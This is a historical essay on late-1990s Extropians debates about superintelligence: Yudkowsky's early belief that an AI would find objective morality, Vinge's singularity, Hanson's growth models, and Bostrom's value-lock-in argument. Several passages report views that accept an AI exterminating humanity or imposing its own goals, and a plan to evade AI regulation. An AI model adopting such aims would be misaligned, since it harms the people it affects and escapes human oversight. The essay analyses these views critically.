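The idea that a superintelligence would discover objective value assumes that a mind can discover value by reasoning. Other members immediately challenged Yudkowsky on this. On 9 December 1996 he complained of "proofs" that the term "self-justifying" was meaningless, and quoted a critic who said that, on Yudkowsky's account, the universe existed for the same reason as Santa Claus. The comparison with a First Cause gives a reason to want the chain of goals to end somewhere, but the chain might just as well end in the itch as in something every mind must accept.

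In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished, 210-kilobyte text on how to build a seed AI, an AI made to understand and improve its own design. He had begun it in answer to More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead to anything greater, and released this temporary version early for the list's debate with Vinge. One section, "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", warned programmers against giving the AI arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals.

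Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that this did not excuse putting in whatever rules one liked, and that doing so would be suicidal. In the same thread, Broderick worried that Yudkowsky had little sense of the last forty or fifty years of philosophy. Broderick had also recommended science fiction, and Yudkowsky's answer was mostly about that.

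Michael Lorrey offered a more Extropian solution. He would tell the AI to follow its own long-term rational self-interest, and he expected it to find that harming others was against that interest. Yudkowsky called this a "coercion", his word for any goal that the AI could not reach by pure logic. Later that day he insisted that nobody should tell the AI anything. But his own directive was also an instruction, because it set the standard by which the AI would accept or reject goals. Any designer has to choose such a standard, and Broderick's question applies to that choice too.

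### Knowing and doing

The weakest step in the argument is from knowing what is right to doing it, and in 2008 Yudkowsky said that his younger self had not thought to state it. He had assumed that "should" names a kind of force, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. His messages at the time were sometimes more guarded. In December 1996 he admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers unbound by ethics, and thought the answer would depend on how far Powers could redesign themselves. Hara Ra quoted this and remarked that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

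Bostrom disputed this step in December 1998. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent being might well recognise good and bad but would not necessarily act on that knowledge, and noted that some very intelligent people are wicked. He proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences and linking them to a system that placed great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that programmers could not foresee everything that would follow from their rules. If they told a machine to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He would prefer a quick death. If the alternative was extermination, he gave imposed values a 1 per cent chance of leading to "paradise" instead. He also thought that making sure the machines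 were kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death, because the machines might know better.

This is a good argument against hasty rules, but it does not answer Bostrom's objection. If a mind can know what is good without caring about it, leaving out the rules will not make it care. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be a real problem if morality did not bind such minds. He wrote that he hoped and prayed they would converge on the correct answers, but saw no way to find out whether they would "short of trying it".

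He gave an argument for convergence in *Singularity Analysis*. A mind that keeps redesigning itself, he reasoned, will keep re-examining its goals. Justified goals will survive each review, while goals that somebody merely imposed will eventually fade and not come back. He put the chance at 85 per cent that, at least in AIs that humans could design, there is a point beyond which the justified goals are certain to prevail. Even without such a point, he thought they were almost certain to prevail. He called it wishful thinking to expect to go on enjoying chocolate after the singularity.

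All this assumes that the mind judges its goals by some standard other than the goals themselves. A mind that wanted only to maximise joy could judge each redesign by whether it would produce more joy, and would then have a good reason to reject any that dropped the aim. *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) came close to describing such a mind. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that he and Bostrom might each build to Yudkowsky's design, with a single difference. Bostrom's would start with the goal of maximising joy, and Yudkowsky's with only an interim goal system, a way of working towards goals it did not yet have. Yudkowsky supposed that somebody had deleted the part of Bostrom's AI that checks goals for justification, or had exempted the initial goals from it. If a programmer can do that, a machine's final goals depend partly on its programmer, however intelligent it becomes. Yet two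 days earlier Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that posthumans would find their own goals whatever they started with, and had called this a formal result.

In March 1999 Yudkowsky said that he had separated the interim goal system from objective morality. The AI would now assume only that one option in any choice is the most correct, and readers could add "to the AI" after "most correct". The design therefore no longer depended on a disputed philosophical claim. The change also weakened the link between the design and the moral argument, because an option that is most correct to the AI need not be right for anybody else.

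### If the right answer is bad for people

Between 1996 and 1998, Yudkowsky came to accept that even a superintelligence that found the objective good and pursued it might be fatal to humanity. In 1996 he had been sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. In "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", he was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", and added that humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years anyway. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, updated in 2000, likewise wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors".

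In *Singularity Analysis* he reduced humanity's fate mainly to two questions.

| Does the superintelligence need to use matter and power efficiently? | Does it consider humans valuable? | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Everyone dies |
| Yes | Yes | People become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | People become superintelligences, at once if it forces them to and otherwise when they are ready |
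| No | No | It leaves people alone, or gives them all the computing capacity they want |

He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. He did not think he needed to know, since he had his interim goal. This was consistent, because if the superintelligence is right by definition, what it would decide about humanity is not a reason for or against building it.

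The case where nothing has objective value is harder for him, because most people would still want to go on living and want their children to live. His calculation gives these wishes no weight. Suppose they do count, and objective value has a 10 per cent chance of existing. If building would gain 10 units of objective value if it exists, but take away 10 units of what people want if it does not, the expected result is 1 − 9 = −8, and building is a mistake. The figures are arbitrary, and the two kinds of value may not be measurable on one scale. But giving people's wishes zero weight is also a choice, and the fourth step of the argument depends on it.

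In the 2008 account, Eliezer1997 argued that anyone who objected that superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that extinction was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case could not say that people *should* not build it. But if nothing is objectively right, refusing to build it is not wrong either, and people who would prefer not to die have reason enough to refuse. The older Yudkowsky traced part of the mistake to having thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, with zero meaning that they contain none. He noticed that equal values would have cancelled out of the decision just as well if every outcome had been worth 100. He also blamed a double standard, since he had been good at finding flaws in other people's positions but had not looked as hard for flaws in his own.

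### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky argued for hurrying because people might otherwise destroy themselves first. In 1996 he expected nanotechnology to turn the Earth into "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that consume everything to make copies of themselves. He wanted to enhance human intelligence first at that time, because he doubted that an unenhanced person could design an AI, but two years later he wanted to build the AI directly. When Billy Brown asked on the list why anyone should build a seed AI, Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He thought that if nuclear war did not kill everyone in 2000, gray goo would do so a few years later, and that trying to slow nanotechnology down would only leave it to someone like Saddam Hussein. Vinge had argued against bans in much the same way.

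(Brown had just agreed with him that a seed AI's goals must be purely rational, since people could not impose lasting constraints on it. Yudkowsky greeted him with "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!" The exaggeration is obvious, but it suggests that he did not feel he had much of the list behind him.)

A dangerous rival technology is a reason to hurry only if hurrying does not make the AI itself much more dangerous. Suppose that an AI built now has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of work would cut this to 10 per cent, but that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone during those years. The chance of surviving is then 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9) with the delay and 50 per cent without it, so waiting is safer despite the serious threat from nanotechnology.

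Yudkowsky would not have accepted the second figure, because he did not think that the makers of a superintelligence could change where it ended up by being careful. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom thought that people should take as many precautions as they had time for, and that sooner was usually but not always better. Yudkowsky replied that delay always did harm, though circumstances might affect how much. He and Bostrom could agree that nanotechnology was dangerous and still disagree about whether to hurry, mainly because they disagreed about whether precautions would work.

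### The plan and the principles

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI, though he preferred 2005. He said these dates were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not his forecast of the most likely date. He defined success as at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step, and failure as the end of all intelligent life in the solar system, though he thought billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure". Neither the AI nor the nanotechnological war had arrived by the end of 2010.

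He did not think a small private group could write a mind unaided, so he wanted to publish the core of the AI as open-source software that anyone could improve. His model of what was possible was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had come up with original ideas in games and chip design. The first products would be mundane tools that helped programmers find errors and made software cheaper, which would give companies a reason to pay for better versions. Eventually, a nonprofit institute would run the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. The surviving text dates from April 2001. In a note, he calls much of the plan obsolete because the Singularity Institute was by then running and intended to use a private research team.

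Yudkowsky's plan gave people outside the project little say. He wrote that the easiest path needed rich supporters in Silicon Valley, computer suppliers who would believe or "turn a blind eye", and no interference from politicians, but he doubted that people would stay ignorant for long enough. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wrote, singularitarians should oppose the rules, evade them if they passed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary. He also expected the final stage to be quick. In August 1999, Leitl described the approach of the singularity as a time that might become too interesting for "monkeys" to survive. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that with self-improving code on a worldwide network and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory connected to it, everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

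Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian partly as someone willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. He said that this had nothing to do with morality or motives, and that people who did not fit the definition were free to help as well. Someone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind did not qualify, but someone who believed that the singularity would exterminate humanity could qualify if they expected it to exterminate them too. The definition does not require that the rest of humanity has agreed to the singularity.

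The document is dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving version is a revision of 19 April 2001. By then Yudkowsky had added passages on Friendly AI, his later term for an AI whose makers design its goals to be, and stay, beneficial to people. In one of them he recalls being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and says that things have since become more complicated. Reading the whole text as a statement of his views in January 2000 would therefore date his change of mind too early.

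## The 1998 debate with Vinge on the Extropians list

By 1998 people interested in the future had talked about the singularity a great deal, but Hanson thought they had made little progress, usually moving on to another aspect before anyone had examined the last one. He decided to hold a debate about one person's version of the idea, and chose Vinge's. On 17 August, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, that Vinge would reply, and that everyone on the list could then join in for two weeks.

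Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists all 34. They include Hanson himself, who contributed, as well as Good, Moravec, Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who did not. Thirteen people wrote comments. The novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin were probably the best known, and many of the others were familiar names on the Extropians list, including Bostrom, Broderick, More, Sandberg, McCluskey and Yudkowsky. An anthology later reprinted eight of the comments as Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, but left out Yudkowsky's, which was the most enthusiastic contribution to the debate.

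Hanson (1998) formally opened the list discussion with *Singularity discussion has begun* on 7 September, a day after the first posts arrived. He said he would be both editor and participant, and would try to make clear in each message which role he was writing in. As editor, he asked people to state a claim before arguing about it, and to offer evidence instead of "just declaring our beliefs".

### What people meant by the singularity

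In his comment, Broderick passed on three meanings of the word that Sandberg had recently distinguished:

- The Transcension, in which people change, by augmentation or uploading, into something completely different and unknowable.
- The Inflexion Point, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, as in the middle of an S-shaped curve.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what goes on.

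In the inflexion point view, progress slows down from then on, which is nearly the opposite of what Vinge had in mind. Sandberg called the Transcension the most dangerous of the three, meaning dangerous to clear thinking. He wrote that people found it so overwhelming that they ended discussions by saying nobody could predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God.

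Bostrom divided the subject differently. He separated the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast ("Verticality") from the claim that people will create minds greater than their own ("Superintelligence") and the claim that nobody can know what comes afterwards ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three. But suppose that machines surpassed people and progress shot up, and people could still foresee the results. Bostrom asked whether the singularity would then have failed to happen, or whether Vinge would merely have been wrong about its nature. He thought this was a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another. (Eleven years later Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings. He said that they fell into three main groups, and credited a 1998 text of Bostrom's, presumably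 this one, with noticing it.)

Bostrom objected most to Unpredictability. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell which actions would make it go well, so nobody has a reason to try. This is a problem for Vinge's advice in the 1993 essay that people should influence how the singularity begins, because that advice makes sense only if they can predict at least a little about what comes after.

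McCluskey disliked the word "singularity" because he thought its mathematical sense encouraged people to imagine a sudden vertical jump. He proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was implying that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. He also reduced his position to two points: that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He regarded verticality as only a plausible side effect.

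### How fast improvement would go

Hanson, on the other hand, thought that speed made Vinge's view radical. In his comment, he accepted that within a century there would probably be a wider variety of minds, including uploads that ran fast and modified themselves, and that easy modifications could produce spurts of economic growth. But he did not accept that smarter minds would make still smarter ones at an ever faster rate.

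He described an engineer who works on making itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, its intelligence can grow to infinity, but people generally make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers that were not part of the debate. The first 1 per cent gain takes 30 days. The time for each later step is proportional to its difficulty and inversely proportional to the engineer's intelligence.

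| Each step compared with the one before | Length of the 101st step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 11 days | Infinitely many steps fit into 3,030 days, a little over eight years |
| 0.5 per cent harder | 18 days | Infinitely many steps fit into 6,060 days |
| 1 per cent harder | 30 days | Every step takes 30 days, and intelligence grows by about 13 per cent a year |
| 2 per cent harder | 80 days | Growth becomes slower and slower |

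Rising difficulty prevents a runaway only if it rises at least as fast as the engineer's ability. In the second row it rises more slowly, so there is still a runaway. The infinity in the first two rows doesn't have to be literal. Sandberg argued in 2009 that an infinity in a growth model probably marks a point where something outside the model takes over, and that the model may still correctly describe the growth before that point.

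Hanson gave several examples of improvement getting harder as fast as ability grew. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ test scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had for decades made engineers in effect much smarter, yet the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, known as Moore's law, had not sped up.

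The first two examples are weak evidence, because students and factory workers cannot redesign their own brains. The chip engineers are much closer to what Vinge described, since they use computers to make better computers. Their progress had been steady, as in the third row.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made the same comparison for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their very rough estimate of the actual increase since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent per point. Hanson's objection still holds on that estimate, but they found that the increase per point has been growing and could pass 15 per cent in the near future.

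Hanson also objected on economic grounds. He argued that a faster or cleverer mind does certain kinds of work more cheaply, which raises the world's output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on. He granted that growth rates might rise with the size of the world economy, but said this would already have been happening for thousands of years and so gave no reason to expect more than the historical trend.

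More questioned two jumps in Vinge's scenario. One was the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, and found it curious that most of Vinge's audiences doubted this but readily accepted the rest. He doubted the rest because humans already had human-level intelligence, and human cognitive scientists had not yet produced anything smarter. A very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for experiments, and its imagination would still be limited. A single AI might think faster than a single person, but people could make up for that by dividing a problem among a community of researchers.

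This last argument is weaker than it looks, because machines could divide up problems too. For a world with millions of fast minds working together on science, More predicted "some impressively swift improvements" but no radical break. He did not explain why the improvements would stop short of one. Yudkowsky still took the general objection seriously. In "Singularity Analysis", which he posted on the day Hanson opened the discussion, he granted that More could be right and that an AI's self-improvement might stall at exactly the human level. He thought this would be the last such obstacle, but called that "just a guess".

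The other jump was to assume that once a superintelligence existed, it would transform everything within days or weeks. Max More thought that this idea came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. To change the world, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

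Benford made a similar point in terms from physics. He wrote that a "simple resistive term", by which he meant glitches, power failures and other people's hostility, can make any singularity non-singular, and that most of humanity would not take part. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at Caltech, replied in *Singularity* (1998) that such interruptions might be temporary, and that a superintelligence might find ways around them. He also drew a useful distinction from Benford's remark, between the time an individual mind needs to become superhuman and the time a society needs to change. Anyone who claims that both are short has to argue for each.

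In his own comment, Sandberg considered whether a small group could leave everyone else behind. He agreed that having one technology helps a group get the next one first, but argued that trade, publication and the increasing speed at which inventions spread work against such a lead. A group that wanted to stay ahead in every field would need specialists in every field, and he guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He noted that nuclear weapons had not given the United States control over everyone else. For a technology to do that, he thought, its owners would have to be far enough ahead to detect and stop every rival, and willing to use it even if desperate opponents struck back. He considered this unlikely for superintelligence because there would be earlier research, prototypes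 and competing groups.

### The argument about timing

Vinge defended his belief in a fast transition mainly by analogy, comparing natural selection, people and machines as problem-solvers. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, complained that this only rephrased a paragraph of the original essay. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very hard to imagine. But Vinge was suggesting that this would probably happen within a few years, and Hanson argued that such a radical claim needed an analysis to support it.

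Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and saw two problems with this if progress means economic growth. Growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although brains had not become faster. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster, but growth had not increased much.

The first fact shows that growth can accelerate without faster processors, but not that faster processors wouldn't accelerate it. The second is more damaging. Finney replied that the world might have had too little computing power for it to matter yet. If computers kept improving, they would do more thinking than all humans within a few decades, and millions of times more later, so problem-solving might increase by a similar factor. He also thought economic growth might stop being a good measure of progress. Laboratories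 could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, which would strain relations between people who pushed ahead and people who held back.

In the selection by Finney and colleagues, Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice. He estimated that even if total computing power was what counted, and it kept growing at its usual rate, the economy would double "maybe" every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

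*Models of Technological Singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) summarises three papers that Hanson wrote in 1998. In one, Hanson fitted the history of the world economy to three periods of steady growth, in which output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. He suggested that another change in the growth rate might come in the twenty-first century. In a second paper, he calculated that the economy might double in months if machines could replace human workers. Hanson therefore doubted Vinge's argument and the speed Vinge inferred from it, but he did not expect the future to look much like the present.

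### What goldfish and butterflies can know

Vinge was surprised that more of the commenters attacked his claim that the world after the singularity is unknowable than any other part of his view. In his experience, people mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison assumed a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can comprehend anything well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have a general language that can describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. An individual can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand and manage things that no member could alone. He saw a fog in which the view gradually fades, as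 it always has, rather than an "opaque wall". He asked Vinge to disavow the wall and to rebuke the many fans who told others not to bother looking beyond it.

Damien Sullivan had made a similar argument in a text he first wrote on the list against Yudkowsky. He compared the difference between a human and a superior being to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The larger machine holds more and runs faster, but both are computers, and he saw no evidence of a mind as far above computers as a computer is above a wristwatch. The argument establishes less than he wanted, because a person who could in principle follow a superhuman plan, given a thousand years and enough paper, still could not predict it in practice.

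Finney (1998) accepted for the sake of argument that people would be like insects to posthumans, and asked what insects can do. They have no understanding in the human sense, but evolution has given them a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including humans, who sometimes try to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive alongside people. Insects therefore predict human behaviour fairly well in the few matters that concern them. Finney argued that people might similarly draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without appreciating the full power of posthuman thought.

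He was right that "unknowable" is too strong, but the butterfly example is less comforting than it may seem. A butterfly can dodge a hand, but it can't anticipate that someone will drain or spray the meadow, and those are the human actions that matter most to butterflies as a group. Similarly, the few things people could predict about posthumans might not include the ones their survival depended on.

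In his reply, Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He suggested that perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human one. It might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions draw on a vast amount of work done below awareness. He added that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so".

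Michael Lorrey later suggested on the list that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people approach it, because they become more intelligent on the way. He added that somebody with no technology might think the Extropians were already past it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" implies that the same traveller arrives on the other side. He compared the change to an early embryo growing into a child, which one can call enhancement, though the word hardly describes what has happened.

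### "O.K. Uncle"

Hanson had planned to keep everyone to Vinge's concept, but on 11 September he told John Clark, another member, that most people still preferred to discuss their own versions. Hanson had been arguing with Yudkowsky about whether AI would advance through a few big breakthroughs or through many little insights that take years to accumulate. Clark had asked what would happen if machines found the little insights astronomically faster. Hanson replied that he would need to hear a reason to expect that, and that he ought to stop answering Yudkowsky until the discussion of Vinge was over.

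Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, objected to the plan itself, replying the same day that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate. He thought people could argue about a specific AI design or projections of computing power because these have assumptions that others can challenge. Without such specifics, they were "battling analogies", which nobody could settle. When Hanson insisted that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people", Yudkowsky said that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity" and that Vinge had only noticed it.

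Vinge then sent a message of his own, which Hanson forwarded on 16 September. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, repeated his two points and said that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. For planning, he distinguished a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. He also ranked the scenarios as he saw them on the morning of 15 September, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

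1. A very hard takeoff that comes out of large numbers of small, networked computers.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea that people and machines gradually merge into a global organism, which Vinge expected to be very gentle.

Vinge put an ellipsis in last place. The second scenario rests on a half-serious law, which he was still repeating in 2005, that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. In his reply to More, he had called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If people went on building software by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, and in ten or fifteen years described the most powerful systems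 in animal terms, he thought the singularity was more likely. This was a good test to propose in 1998 because it separated the two scenarios long before either could be complete. Programmers have since come much closer to his second description by training large neural networks whose inner workings they do not design.

Hanson gave up thirty-three minutes after forwarding the message, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to hold people's attention. As far as he could tell, Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but they were not part of his concept, and he was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson compared him to Drexler, who he thought had privately said much the same about nanotechnology and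 had not defended it in public either.

The complaint was fair about the speed of takeoff, since Vinge had put a very hard takeoff at the top of his list and supported it with an analogy from which no one could calculate anything. It was less fair to suggest that he had nothing specific to say, because his test for the Counterpoint was more precise than most of what the others offered.

Two days later Hanson returned to Yudkowsky after all, saying that a passage in "Staring into the Singularity" was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the passage, computers reach human equivalence and take over improving computers. Each doubling of their speed then takes half as long as the one before, until the speed is infinite. Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it was the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have fallen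 as the human population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it was the thinking that went into computer research, then hiring twice as many researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't think anyone expected that.

Yudkowsky answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and had never been a technical argument. He insisted that feedback greatly speeds things up and pushes them to extremes. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback existed, but Sullivan had already asked whether it would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential" and saw no reason why it should be. All four rows of the table above contain feedback, but only two contain an explosion.

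Yudkowsky's final reason for believing in the singularity was that he thought he could bring it about. Given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he expected to have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He also posted a parody in biblical style, in which the singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and a "cognitive engineer" called Yudkowsky. Each describes it in the terms of his own profession, and the parody ends with them "still debating."

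### The park benches

The participants wrote very little about danger, though Vinge wrote more than most. He told Brin that his version of the singularity did not exclude "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". He told Sandberg that an arms race to superintelligence, the case he singled out again in 2003, might bring about "a real extinction event". He told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer". Two weeks later he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, which was roughly what he hoped would not happen. None of the fifteen selected posts discusses this, though other messages in the archive may.

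Vinge also attached an essay to his reply, meant to reassure. Many people feared the posthuman era because they knew how humans treat animals, a comparison he had made himself in 1993. He now suggested bacteria and business corporations as better models. Bacteria pass genes to one another across species, and when a company fails its employees take their knowledge elsewhere, so the losers of a competition still contribute to what comes next. He thought such a world did not have to be cruel, though he admitted it would still be frightening because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

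Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity. If he had to choose a side, he wrote, "I'm with Them". He argued that any superintelligence that exterminated people would have reasons so good that its victims would agree if they were equally intelligent. He thought fixed goals were dangerous, since a machine ordered to serve humans might come to understand "serve" as "exterminate", but his remedy was again to impose no goals at all. Vinge said that he felt "great emotional resonance" with these views but distrusted the feeling. He noted that many successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, though he added that this was sometimes true.

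Bostrom came closest to the later fear of a superintelligence that wants the wrong thing while arguing against Unpredictability. He reasoned that people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and should therefore be able to influence what they valued. The superintelligences would then use their advanced technology to make the world conform to their values. To predict the future, one could list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold when somebody built the first superintelligence, and work out what a world with as much as possible of each value would contain. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". Once events had taken one of the tracks, they would move inexorably towards its end. He admitted that the end might be hard to calculate, even for something as simple as the greatest total amount of pleasure.

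The hypothesis requires a superintelligence to keep the values it starts with, and Bostrom said that it would. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to "revolt" and choose a worthier purpose, because the tendency to do so was at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence, he said, might quite plausibly devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. This contradicted Yudkowsky's view that imposed goals would fade, and the two men argued about it that December.

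Bostrom said only that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build the park-bench machine, and went back to the values that people might choose. He did not treat the example as a warning, though a few lines earlier he had allowed that a superintelligence could end up with unintended values if its makers made a serious mistake. Such a mistake could happen even if nobody wanted a universe of park benches. He did not discuss how easy it would be to make one in 1998, but did so in later papers.

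## Would a superintelligence be friendly? The arguments of 2000

In the spring of 2000 the Extropians had to answer Bill Joy, who wanted to stop some of the research they hoped for. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, so it was hard to dismiss him as ignorant of computers. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the cover story of Wired's April issue, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make human beings an endangered species. Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because small groups, or even single people, might eventually be able to use them. He wrote that he would feel morally obliged to stop helping a line of research if he ever concluded that it endangered humanity.

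The magazine was on sale by 13 March, when M. E. Smith, who read the list's archive without subscribing, recommended the article to members. Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, found it thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian". Smith expected many on the list to disagree with Joy's view that people could and should prevent the end of humanity, but thought most of humanity would side with Joy once they heard about the issue. By the next day the list had a thread called "Luddites are everywhere!", in which a member named John found it sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. More had not read the article yet, but he offered to pass members' questions to a private email list where Joy and others were already discussing it.

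In April, Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. On the panel, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machines fairly soon, while John Holland and John Koza, both known for programs that evolve, did not. Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which five decades of spending had not delivered because the theory was not good enough. The panel also argued about relinquishment, Joy's term for giving up dangerous technologies. Koza gave him some support, while Kurzweil, Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle opposed him. Joy offered few details beyond citing arms control treaties and their inspections.

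A list member in the audience recalled Joy putting the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. He thought many of Joy's worries were valid but suspected him of seeking fame. He agreed with Merkle but complained that Merkle had joked instead of addressing Joy's points.

The Extropy Institute's official answer was less divided. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More (2000) accused Joy of not having read earlier thinkers on these technologies, and called relinquishment unrealistic. In a press release of 18 May, Extropy Institute (2000) quoted More's two main objections, that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands" and that it would mean complicity "in the face of entropy and death". The first is Vinge's argument against bans. The second is that people will die of age and disease while they wait for better technology.

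Kurzweil's position was closer to Joy's than the press release suggests. In a letter to the magazine, which a member copied to the list as *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he accepted that an ethical response had to include some relinquishment. He said that he and Joy differed over its "granularity". If people abandoned whole fields, he argued, the least responsible practitioners would continue the work underground. In *Promise and Peril* that October, Kurzweil (2000) called the technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

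These replies work best against the danger that somebody will misuse a technology, because then it matters a great deal who has it first. They are weaker against a superintelligence with aims of its own, because a responsible owner offers little protection if no owner can control it. The press release did not cover what such a mind would want. A member who had nothing against building one raised that question on the list in September.

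### A new institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded SIAI on 27 July 2000, with initial money from Brian Atkins. According to Timelines, the institute gave its primary purpose on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A message Yudkowsky wrote at about the start of September is probably earlier evidence of its purpose, since people file tax returns after the year ends. Somebody on the Extropians list had asked whether the founders meant, among other possibilities, to "exercise a belief system", and Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that their analysis had shown this to be significantly more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable.

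The two statements are compatible, but the shorter one leaves out "Friendly". When the institute announced its tax-exempt status through the Foresight Institute in 2001, it listed Friendly AI among the subjects it analysed and said it was beginning to "evangelize" the idea to other AI projects. In September 2000 it still had little to show them. Yudkowsky published version 2.2 of "Coding a Transhuman AI", the design text he had begun in 1998, on 7 September, but its section on Friendly AI was still unpublished in late October.

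### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

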